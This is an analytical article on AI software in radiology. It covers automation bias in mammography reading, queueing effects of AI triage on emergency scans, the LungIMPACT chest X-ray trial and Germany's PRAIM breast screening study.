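Readers don't necessarily do worse with AI overall. In another eye-tracking study, from the Netherlands, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). They spent more time on the areas that the software had flagged and less on the rest of the breast (summarized in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). A good aid should shift attention this way, but the same shift could lead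 a reader to miss a cancer in the rest of the breast.

Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set thresholds so that the software misses as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss a false mark. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, because marks take time. Median reading time was 25 seconds for a case with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

### Prompts for rare cancers

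Two-thirds of the cases in the Nottingham study had cancer. Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has run a series of experiments on what happens when targets are rare and software misses one. Her volunteers, who were not radiologists, learned to recognise cancers pasted into real, normal mammograms. They then searched thousands of images, some with a red box meant to mark a cancer.

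In Kunar, Watson and colleagues' *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, 24 people searched 5,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. An alert box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, appeared elsewhere in 20 and was absent in 20. The same people also searched a shorter set in which half the images contained a cancer. Another 24 people had searched similar images without boxes.

| | Cancers missed when half of images have one | Cancers missed when 2% of images have one |
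|---|---|---|
| No software (separate group) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on the image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

Leaving some cancers without a box did little harm when cancers were common. When cancers were rare, people missed a quarter of those without a box, about two and a half times the miss rate of people who had no software. The researchers decided which cancers got a box, so the unmarked ones should have been no harder to see. This is an advantage over clinical studies, where the cancers that software misses may be faint.

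Averaged over all 100 rare cancers, people with the boxes missed about 11.5%, no better than the 10.2% missed without software. The comparison is imperfect because the group without boxes searched only 1,000 images at this prevalence, and people searching 5,000 may have become tired or careless.

The increase in misses when a cancer has no box is also less robust than the table suggests. When Kunar and colleagues made the task more realistic, with four kinds of cancer and four kinds of harmless lump, people missed 16% of the rare cancers that had no box, while a group without software had missed 20%. But people in the experiment with boxes also raised false alarms on 32% of the empty, unmarked images, against 13% in the group without software. A rough calculation from these averages gives a discriminability (d′) of 1.4 with boxes and 2.0 without software. People in the experiment with boxes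 seem to have avoided extra misses only by calling far more images abnormal.

Showing the boxes later reduces some errors. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing the boxes with the image and showing them only after people had given a first answer. A tenth of the images had a cancer. People missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared at once and 21% when they came later. The improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place. When a cancer had no box, answering first made no significant difference. When people could choose whether to see the boxes, they asked for them on only 34% of images.

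Wording also matters. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced the boxes with a written message beside the mammogram and showed different versions to four groups of students, 152 in all. Two groups saw a message only when the software suspected cancer, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two saw a message on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on those where the software did not suspect cancer. Each student judged 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer, and the software correctly flagged 20 of those 30.

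The students missed the fewest cancers when they saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. This version did not lead to more false alarms. Over-reliance remained, however. Across the four groups, students missed more of the cancers that the software had not flagged, and the gap was wider when every image had a message. (The "Cancer Likely" group oddly showed the reverse, missing more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain it.)

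Patterson and Kunar did not test a group with no software, so some or all of the gap could reflect the benefit of correct messages rather than harm from missing ones. The comparison between versions is still relevant to pre-screening services that would label every low-scoring case "normal". If radiologists behave like the students, that label is riskier than leaving the case blank.

Warnings can reduce over-reliance if they are strong. In Kunar and Watson's *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a mild statement about the software's errors had no effect, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were rarer. Disclosing the software's accuracy made people worse at finding cancer, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, which summarises a 2024 paper by Kunar and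 two co-workers. People may find an accuracy figure reassuring even when it is meant to make them cautious.

### Relying on software that is usually right

Some of this reliance may be rational. If a program is usually right, an unflagged case is less likely to contain a cancer, so it makes sense for a reader to want more evidence before recalling the woman. In the worked example, one in 167 mammograms contains a cancer, but only one in 2,000 of those the software does not flag.

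Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds of cancer if unflagged = odds before × (share of cancers unflagged ÷ share of healthy cases unflagged)

The software in the example leaves 5% of cancers and 60% of healthy cases unflagged, so the odds of cancer fall by a factor of twelve when a case is unflagged. An ideal reader would then require evidence twelve times as strong, which moves her criterion by ln(12) ÷ d′ standard deviations. If she finds 75% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women on her own, her d′ is 2.3 and her criterion moves by 1.1 standard deviations. On the unflagged cases, her sensitivity falls from 75% to 34% and her specificity rises from 95% to 99.7%.

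That is a bigger fall than Taib and colleagues measured, and it involves no laziness. Among the 6,000 unflagged women, the ideal reader finds about one of the three cancers instead of about two, and recalls about 280 fewer healthy women. This is a good trade-off by the rate of 111 recalls per cancer that Fan and colleagues derived for Europe.

But the calculation only works if the absence of a flag is informative, and in the Nottingham test set it was not. The software missed 35% of the cancers and left 30% of the healthy cases unmarked, so a negative result should not have changed a reader's mind. The readers had no way of knowing this, and they would have been unlikely to learn it in ordinary practice, where feedback is late and incomplete. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in performance after a software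 or equipment update, and she recommends regular local checks.

The calculation also assumes that the software's errors are independent of the radiologist's, but software and people tend to miss the same cancers. The program may give a faint tumour a low score for the same reason that the radiologist is unsure about it. The missing flag then partly repeats what she has already seen, so she should shift her criterion less than the formula implies.

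Bayes' rule justifies asking for stronger evidence when no alert appears, but it doesn't justify failing to look. A student in the simulator who glanced at a gauge in its red zone had ample evidence of a problem. Looking less often can still be sensible if people use the time for something better. For example, a radiologist can reasonably hurry through unflagged mammograms to spend more time on flagged ones, but not just to finish early.

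A screening service pays a radiologist to read unflagged cases so that she can catch the cancers the software missed, but a radiologist who sensibly defers to the software is bad at catching them. A programme that assumes she will find 75% of those cancers, because that is what she finds on her own, may get less than half the protection it planned for.

### When nobody opens the case

If the software clears the 6,000 mammograms instead, all three cancers go undetected. Over-reliance weakens the case for having a human read the low-risk mammograms, since 6,000 readings may find only one extra cancer rather than two. A supporter of clearing could fairly call this a poor use of scarce radiologists.

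However, there are more chances to correct a mistake when a radiologist has opened the case. A second radiologist may catch what the first one missed, and if cancer appears later, the service can look up who read the mammogram and what they wrote. When the software clears a case, no radiologist reviews it until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screen, unless the service includes it in an audit sample.

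The program's mistakes are also likely to follow a different pattern from those of relaxed radiologists, who miss different cancers on different days and may notice what a colleague would have missed. A program with a fixed threshold gives the same image the same score every time, so if it fails to detect a certain kind of tumour, every woman with that kind of tumour is wrongly told that no cancer was found.

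## Emergency scans: moving flagged cases to the front of the queue

For emergency scans, the software only reorders the worklist, so radiologists still find a brain bleed that it fails to flag, but later, and the delay can harm the patient. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) cites trial data showing that for every 15 minutes sooner doctors treat strokes caused by a blocked artery, about four more patients in a hundred end up with less disability.

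### From the scanner to the worklist

Most of these products look for one condition in which minutes or hours matter. The common targets are bleeding in the brain (haemorrhage), a blocked artery in the brain, and a clot in the arteries of the lung (pulmonary embolism). Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, count more than 87 such products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

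When a scan finishes, the hospital's system sends a copy to the software, often on a remote server. The software checks that it can handle that type of scan, for example a head CT without contrast dye, and classifies the scan as positive or negative. Processing usually takes two to six minutes, according to figures for a dozen haemorrhage products in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025). A positive result may trigger a phone alert or an email, mark the scan in the worklist, or move it to the top.

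### Who waits longer

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, on average one every 12.5 minutes. Each scan takes her 10 minutes on average, so she is busy 80% of the time. Her reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reads and a few long ones. She finishes each scan before starting another, and flagged scans take no longer to read than others. If she reads in order of arrival, the mean wait is 40 minutes, even though she is free a fifth of the time, because random arrivals bunch together.

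Now let software flag 10% of the scans. Any new arrival has an 80% chance of finding the radiologist busy, and the scan in front of her then has 10 minutes still to run on average. (It would be five if every read took exactly 10 minutes, but a new scan is more likely to arrive during a long read than a short one.) So every scan, flagged or not, waits an average of 8 minutes for her to finish what she is doing. A flagged scan then waits only for other flagged scans ahead of it, while an unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for any flagged scan that arrives in the meantime. The standard formulas for a queue with two priority classes are

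wait if flagged = 8 ÷ (1 − F)

wait if unflagged = 8 ÷ [(1 − F) × (1 − 0.8)]

where F is the share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans take up. With 10% flagged, F is 10% of 80%, or 0.08.

| Share of scans flagged | Mean wait if flagged | Mean wait if unflagged | Mean wait of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 min | 40 min |
| 10% | 8.7 min | 43.5 min | 40 min |
| 20% | 9.5 min | 47.6 min | 40 min |
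| 40% | 11.8 min | 58.8 min | 40 min |

The average wait across all scans stays the same, because sorting gives the radiologist no extra reading time. Flagged scans wait less only because unflagged ones wait more, including any emergency the software misses. With 10% of scans flagged, a missed emergency waits 3.5 minutes longer than it would have without the software, and 35 minutes longer than if the software had caught it. With 40% flagged, those differences are 19 and 47 minutes.

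Emergencies as a group still come out ahead if the software flags a larger share of them than of scans in general, which any useful program does. Thompson and colleagues weight the two waits by the program's sensitivity:

mean wait of emergencies = sensitivity × wait if flagged + (1 − sensitivity) × wait if unflagged

With a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 88% and disease in one scan in ten, the software flags about 20% of scans and cuts the average wait for an emergency from 40 minutes to 11. Thompson and colleagues calculate a larger reduction in the same setting, 36 minutes rather than 29, because they assume that the radiologist interrupts the current scan when a flagged one arrives. They acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish the scan they are reading.

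The time saved depends far more on how busy the reader is. When the reader is busy 30% of the time, scans read in order of arrival wait only about four minutes, so moving flagged cases forward saves almost no time.

Moving flagged scans to the front leaves the average wait across all scans unchanged only if flagged scans take as long to read as the rest. If they take longer, which seems likely, the average wait rises slightly because the other scans wait behind slower reads.

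Hospitals increasingly run several of these programs on one list. Mastrianni and colleagues, who also work at the FDA, modelled this for brain imaging and found that the software shortened waits for the conditions it looked for but could substantially delay other urgent cases. The last row of the table shows the worked example with four programs, each flagging a different 10% of scans. Flagged scans wait 12 minutes, and an emergency that none of the programs looks for waits 59. If the hospital ranks the four conditions by urgency, their waits become about 9, 10, 13 and 15 minutes, but unflagged scans still wait 59.

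A single program can have the same effect if it looks for many conditions. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025) describes one that flags seven conditions on abdominal scans, including bowel obstruction and an inflamed gallbladder.

### How much time hospitals have saved

The queueing arithmetic predicts large gains on crowded lists and small ones elsewhere. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 11,252 CT scans for suspected lung clots at the University of Chicago, taken before and after the hospital installed a program made by Aidoc. For patients who had a clot, the mean time from scan to first report fell from 69 to 47 minutes in working hours. At nights, weekends and holidays it went from 45 to 42 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance.

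The team's timestamps offer an explanation. In working hours a new scan of some kind joined the list every 2.2 minutes, against every 3.2 minutes at other times. With three radiologists and about six minutes per scan, which is what the team's model assumed, the readers would have been busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% otherwise. The model predicted savings of 30 minutes and 2 minutes, close to what happened. It also predicted that a fourth radiologist in working hours would cut the software's benefit to almost nothing, since there would be little queue left to jump. (A fourth radiologist would also have shortened the wait for everyone else.)

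This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital over more than four years, so other changes could have contributed. The researchers also dropped about a third of the scans because staff had entered completion times that were later than the report. The model's good fit depends on assuming three radiologists, but the department usually had three or four. The researchers reported turnaround times only for patients with clots, so the study can't show how much longer other patients waited.

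Results elsewhere are mixed, as one would expect if the benefit depends heavily on the local queue. Among the earlier lung-clot studies that Thompson, Fergus and colleagues list, two found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could be due to chance, and one found a significant saving of 12 minutes. For clots found on scans done for another reason, one team saw the median turnaround drop from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, while another found no significant change.

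Studies of brain haemorrhage show a similar split between routine and emergency lists. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (2018), Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues ran their program for eleven weeks on 347 head scans ordered as routine. It upgraded 94 to urgent, 60 of which showed a bleed. Radiologists interpreted the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the rest after a median of 512. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) presents this as a reduction from 512 minutes to 19, but the two figures describe different scans from the same weeks. The program's sensitivity was 70%, so it left roughly 25 bleeds in the routine queue.

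There is less to gain from reordering emergency lists. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, studied 8,723 head scans, 1,829 of which the software had flagged. Among the emergency scans, he found no significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged ones, probably because they were already opening all of them promptly.

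Showing that patients benefit is harder. Alhasan and colleagues report that the time from arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 to 68 minutes with haemorrhage software, but the savings they give for individual products, which range from 5 to 12 minutes, are easier to believe. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* (2022) describes a study in which reports came 8 minutes sooner and patients' stays were 46 minutes shorter. Faster reporting could hardly account for all of that difference, so something else had probably changed as well.

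The results for blocked brain arteries are more convincing because treatment also started sooner. In one group of patients in the 2026 review, the treatment team heard about each case 22 minutes sooner than under standard care, and doctors began the procedure to reach the clot 23 minutes sooner.

### Flags that nobody acts on

All the queueing results assume that the radiologist takes flagged scans first. If the software only puts a coloured mark beside a scan and she still reads the list in order of arrival, nobody's wait changes. If she acts on half of the flags, the effect on the queue is the same as halving both the program's sensitivity and its false alarms. In the example with one diseased scan in ten, the average emergency's wait is then shortened by 13 minutes instead of 29.

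A radiologist may have good reasons to ignore a flag. Alhasan and colleagues estimate that only 50 to 61% of scans flagged for brain haemorrhage in an ordinary emergency department contain a bleed. A flag also has no effect if it arrives after she has opened the scan, which is quite possible on a quiet night when the program takes four minutes. She may also be dealing with another emergency.

If the software moves the scan up the list automatically, the radiologist doesn't have to notice the mark. O'Neill, Xi and co-workers, in a 2021 study included in Alhasan and colleagues' meta-analysis, reported that this kind of reordering shortened turnaround for head scans with a bleed. But reordering the list helps only if the wait for a reading is what delays the patient's care. An alert sent directly to the stroke team can also start the next step.

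### Chest X-rays and the LungIMPACT trial

Chest X-rays seemed well suited to reordering because the queues could be very long. In 2019 Annarumma and co-workers trained a neural network to sort them by urgency, then simulated radiologists reading them in that order. The mean delay before a report on an X-ray with critical findings fell from 11.2 days to 2.7, according to the review *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. So large a reduction was possible only because X-rays had been waiting more than a week. The simulation could not show whether anyone would have received treatment sooner.

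LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in England, tested AI prioritisation of chest X-rays in the diagnosis of lung cancer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays that primary care staff had requested at five NHS trusts. The trial randomised days rather than patients. On prioritisation days, a program called qXR sent the worklist a notification for every X-ray it suspected was abnormal, so that staff could report it at once. On the other days it sent none. Staff reading the X-rays could see the program's markings on both kinds of day, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering.

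| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only those within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to report changed by more than chance would explain. The stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ either.

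The null result makes sense because a report that arrives 13 hours earlier shortens a 46-day path to diagnosis by about 1%, unless it lets the patient skip a later queue, which seldom happened. In England the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025, and only 172 people in the trial had a CT on the same day as their X-ray, 88 on prioritisation days and 84 on other days.

In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, a radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and sent suspicious cases straight to a same-day CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the study included only 49 cancers. LungIMPACT deliberately left local arrangements as they were (also stated in the trial team's announcement, NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*).

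With 558 cancers, the trial can't rule out that prioritization shortened the time to diagnosis by up to 17%, or about eight days, but a report that comes half a day earlier seems unlikely to achieve that without more same-day scans. The 13-hour difference may also overstate the gain, because some of it may be extra delay for the comparison group. An X-ray taken on a Tuesday without prioritization was often still waiting on Wednesday, when flagged cases could overtake it.

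The software also flagged many of the X-rays. The counts in the trial's review of disagreements between software and reporters imply that it marked a suspicious opacity on at least a fifth of all the X-rays, and it looked for 28 other kinds of finding. A list with that many flagged cases is closer to the bottom of the queueing table than to the top.

In the trial, the software classified the X-ray as normal in 55 of the 558 cancer cases. Reporters noticed something abnormal in 22 of these, and those patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days, against 38 days when software and reporter both found an abnormality. That gap could be chance. In the other 33 cases the reporter also called the X-ray normal, and the median was 177 days. The numbers are small and the analysis was unplanned, but the results suggest that when software and reporter both miss a cancer, the diagnosis is delayed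 by far more time than reordering the queue could save.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that services like these should not include worklist prioritisation when they install chest X-ray software. They suggest that an AI flag should instead prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, follow-up tests. A randomised trial of prioritisation is under way in Glasgow.

### Pushing unflagged scans back

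Alhasan and colleagues also support moving scans without a flag down the queue. They write that in a typical emergency department, more than 98% of the head scans that the software marks as negative have no bleed, which supports "confident deprioritization" of those scans.

That figure is the negative predictive value, and it makes the software look better than it is, as it does for cleared mammograms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the software has the pooled sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) of commercial products. It flags 90 scans with bleeds and 45 healthy ones, leaving 865 unflagged. Of those, 98.8% have no bleed, but 90% of all the scans had no bleed to begin with, and the software has missed 10 of the 100 bleeds.

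The software is also more likely to miss some dangerous types of bleed. Commercial products catch 95% of bleeds within the brain tissue, but only about 84% of epidural bleeds (between the skull and the brain's outer lining) and of subarachnoid bleeds (in the fluid-filled space around the brain), both of which often need urgent treatment.

Sensitivity also falls in routine use, by about 8 percentage points for bleeds overall and 13 for epidural ones. Alhasan and colleagues warn that current software cannot be relied on alone to rule out these two types, which is in tension with their advice on deprioritising.

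If deprioritising only means that flagged scans go first, a missed bleed waits slightly longer in the worked example, 45 minutes instead of 40. The delay is much longer if the hospital also puts unflagged head scans behind everything else. Suppose that 30% of the radiologist's list is head scans and the software doesn't examine the rest.

| | Flagged head scans | Other scans | Unflagged head scans |
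|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 40 min | 40 min | 40 min |
| Flagged scans first | 8 min | 41 min | 41 min |
| Flagged first, unflagged head scans last | 8 min | 20 min | 98 min |

Moving unflagged head scans to the back of the queue more than doubles the wait for patients whose bleeds the software missed. It doesn't help patients whose bleeds the software found, because their scans were already at the front. All the time saved goes to the other scans, so the policy makes sense only if those are more likely to contain an emergency than unflagged head scans are. In this example, about one unflagged head scan in 85 contains a bleed, and some of the rest will contain emergencies that the software does not look for. Routine follow-up scans are probably safer to delay.

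The proposal is much weaker for high-risk patients. Alhasan and colleagues put the prevalence of bleeding at 35 to 37% in groups such as trauma patients, and at that rate about one in 18 unflagged scans contains a bleed.

Averages also hide the longest waits. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat and colleagues simulated a chest X-ray worklist and found that reordering cut the average turnaround for critical findings from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50, according to the review *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* (2024). But when the software wrongly called a critical X-ray normal and sent it to the end of the list, the wait could become dangerously long. A hospital can limit this by setting a maximum waiting time, after which a scan moves to the front regardless of how the software classified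 it.

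## Breast screening in Germany: reading cases already marked normal

Software in German breast screening has affected what radiologists expect to find by tagging more than half of the examinations "normal" in the worklist. Two radiologists still read every examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

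### A tag before the reading, an alert after it

The software, Vara MG, comes from the Berlin company Vara, whose staff were among the researchers. One set of neural networks is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible and tags an examination "normal" only if its score is very low. A second set is tuned to avoid false alarms and picks out examinations that look highly suspicious. Vara used older German mammograms to set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged normal, about 1.5% would qualify for an alert, and the rest would get neither.

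Radiologists see the tag in the worklist before they open the case. The program also has a tab that lists only the tagged examinations, so radiologists can read them quickly one after another.

The alert, which the researchers call a safety net, appears only after the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. It marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. This resembles the delayed boxes that helped Kunar's volunteers. The tag marking cases as normal is closer to the riskier "Cancer Absent" messages in Patterson and Kunar's experiment.

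### Radiologists who chose their own cases

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. The software scored every examination, but radiologists could read each one either in Vara's viewer or in their usual program, where they got no help from the AI. The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had submitted the report in Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 examinations and the control group had 201,079. In 59% of the AI group's examinations, only one reader had used the viewer.

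During data collection, the researchers learned that some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because marks made in one program did not display well in the other, which was awkward at consensus meetings, and because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together.

The AI group therefore had more of the easy cases. The software had tagged 59.4% of its examinations as normal, against 53.3% in the control group. This difference makes the AI's benefit look smaller in the raw figures, where radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. If both groups had contained the same share of tagged examinations, the figures would have been about 6.9 and 5.6.

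Recall rates are harder to compare. The raw rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, and adjusting both groups to the same mix of tags widens the gap, to about 47 and 36. Radiologists who recall many women had apparently used the viewer more often, so the researchers also had to adjust for who read each examination.

They did this by estimating e, the probability that an examination would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had the tag. They then gave each examination a weight:

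weight in the AI group = 1 − e

weight in the control group = e

Overlap weighting in effect compares radiologists with themselves. Suppose a pair of radiologists used Vara's viewer for 900 of their 1,000 tagged examinations. Each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 gets a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 90. A pair who always used the viewer get zero weight because they have no examinations without it for comparison.

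The researchers changed their analysis plan midway, which usually raises suspicion. However, they tested several methods on simulated data, kept the only one that removed the bias with enough statistical power, and published the anonymised data for others to check.

However, the weights cannot correct for anything a radiologist noticed after opening a case. If she opened a mammogram in Vara's viewer, saw a lump and moved to her usual program to report it, the cancer was counted in the control group. The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, which found a difference of 0.8% where there should have been none. They took this as a sign that no confounding remained, but the uncertainty around the figure runs from −10% to +12%. A placebo analysis also can't show whether radiologists moved cases for unrecorded reasons.

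### Where the extra cancers came from

After the adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the increase in cancers found probably comes from the alert. The program showed it for 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The total increase was 1.0 per 1,000. The researchers write that these cancers would have been missed otherwise, which is true only if the other radiologist would have missed them too. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women.

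It is less clear how much the extra detections help women. About 0.6 of the extra 1.0 detections per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Radiologists in the AI group also found fewer of the fastest-growing invasive cancers, 0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000, but this is one of many subgroups, so the difference may also be due to chance. The paper has no data on interval cancers, which the researchers planned to examine after two to three years of follow-up.

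The alert comes after a person has read the mammogram, so only the "normal" tag is pre-screening. That tag has to be judged mainly by the time it saves and the cancers it may cause readers to miss.

### How fast radiologists read tagged examinations

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, or four seconds for each of its four images. They spent 30 seconds on examinations with no tag or alert and 99 seconds on those with an alert.

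The tag may not have caused the difference. The software tags the easiest mammograms, which radiologists would read quickly anyway, and the researchers could measure reading times only in Vara's viewer, so there is no control group. But expectation can affect speed, as it did in the chest X-ray experiments. The tag may therefore have saved additional time, but PRAIM can't show how much.

### Cancers among the tagged examinations

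Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (23 per 100,000). At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36.

The gap could be due to chance because there were so few cancers. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. If the gap is real, either radiologists looked less carefully at mammograms marked normal, or the tagged examinations that stayed in Vara's viewer contained fewer cancers.

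The recall rates seem to be evidence against careless reading. If radiologists had trusted the tag too much, they should have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled 12.3 per 1,000 in the AI group and 10.8 in the control group. The untagged examinations make this evidence less reassuring.

| Per 1,000 examinations | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged: sent to consensus meeting | 51.9 | 50.9 | +2% |
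| Tagged: woman recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 | +13% |
| Tagged: cancer found | 0.13 | 0.23 | −45% |
| Untagged: sent to consensus meeting | 230 | 176 | +30% |
| Untagged: woman recalled | 91.6 | 69.9 | +31% |
| Untagged: cancer found | 15.7 | 12.5 | +25% |

These are raw rates, not adjusted for which radiologists read which examinations. Radiologists in the AI group were generally quicker to suspect cancer. They sent 30% more of the untagged examinations to a consensus meeting than the control group did, and accepted alerts account for only a small part of this difference. They sent only 2% more of the tagged examinations. Relative to their own habits, they were more lenient with tagged examinations, as one would expect if the tag reassured them. The researchers suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias in a useful way, by making false recalls less likely.

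But moving cases between programs would produce the same pattern. A radiologist who found something odd in a tagged mammogram had a good reason to report it in her usual program, because colleagues could see her marks there at the consensus meeting. Both the referral and any cancer would then be counted in the control group.

Among examinations tagged normal, 1.0% of recalled women in the AI group had cancer, against 2.2% in the control group. Among untagged examinations, the figures were 17% and 18%. If radiologists had only become stricter about what to recall, the share of recalled women with cancer should have risen, because they would have dropped the weakest suspicions first. A lower share fits better with either hurried reading, which makes people worse at telling cancer from normal tissue, or a shortage of cancers. The paper documents that radiologists moved difficult cases out of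 the viewer, so selection probably explains part of the gap, but less careful reading could still explain much of it.

Interval cancers could help to separate the explanations. If radiologists overlooked cancers in tagged mammograms, more of these women than of the control group should later develop symptoms. But sixteen missing cancers would be hard to detect this way, even among 155,000 women.

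Even if careless reading explains the entire gap, the loss is 16 cancers, about 1% of the 1,679 that radiologists found in the AI group and far fewer than the 204 that followed an alert. The German figures support keeping the alert more strongly than showing the tag. A programme could use the alert without the tag and give up only whatever time the tag saves.

### If nobody had read the tagged examinations

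The researchers also simulated a service in which the software closes every tagged examination, which a trial in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested on real patients. They removed all recalls and cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group and left everything else unchanged. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group. Recall fell to 32.6 per 1,000, 15% below the control group, and the number of readings fell by 56.7%.

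This makes clearing look better than it is, because the simulated service keeps the alert, whose gain hides the loss from clearing. In a fairer comparison, within the AI group alone, clearing the tagged examinations would have missed 20 cancers and spared 1,885 healthy women a recall, or about 94 for each cancer missed. In the control group, it would have missed 25 cancers and spared 1,137 healthy women, or about 45 for each cancer, close to the 40 to 1 of the Norwegian replay. Both groups' rates are below Fan and colleagues' break-even rate of 111 to 1 for Europe.

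The two ratios differ because radiologists in the AI group recalled more of the tagged examinations and found fewer cancers in them. The simulation uses their results to estimate what human reading adds, so if the tag made them less careful, it also made clearing examinations without a human reader look better than it is. A service deciding whether to drop human readers should base the estimate on radiologists who have not seen the tag.

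Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the others, so clearing the tagged 56.7% of examinations would save only about 43% of the reading time. The means are much higher than the medians because a few readings take very long. Based on the whole study, cancer would be found in about one in 70 of the remaining examinations, instead of one in 160.

### Reading in a different order

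Vara's tab of tagged examinations also changes reading order, so a radiologist may read a long run of mammograms, almost all normal, and then a list with most of the cancers. Across both groups, radiologists found one cancer in every 5,800 tagged examinations. British rules require a screening reader to interpret at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so someone reading only tagged examinations at that pace could go more than a year without finding a cancer.

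Most of the evidence on reading order predates AI sorting. Researchers worried that people tire of searching, as radar operators in the Second World War seemed to after half an hour. If both radiologists read a batch in the same order, they may both be tired when they reach the same women's cases. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple remedy in 46 English screening centres. For each batch, software randomly chose whether the second reader saw the cases in the same order as the first or in reverse.

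Among 1,194,147 women, readers found cancer in 0.88% when they read cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read them in the same order. Recall rates and disagreements between readers did not change either. An effect of tiredness could hardly have shown up, because readers did not find fewer cancers as a batch went on. They did recall fewer women, with an individual reader recalling 6.4% at the first position in a batch and 4.6% at the fortieth.

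The median batch had only 35 cases. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues later reanalysed the same trial in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), joining batches that readers had worked through without a break of at least 20 minutes. Over 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the mean reading time from 74 seconds to 55. Sensitivity stayed level, even counting cancers that appeared within three years. The pattern held whichever end of the list readers started from, so differences between the women screened don't explain it.

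The 2024 analysis concludes that readers apply a stricter criterion for recall as a session goes on, while their ability to tell cancers from normal cases stays the same. It explains this with Wolfe's model of how people search for rare targets. English readers recall many women, so at first they can become stricter without missing more cancers.

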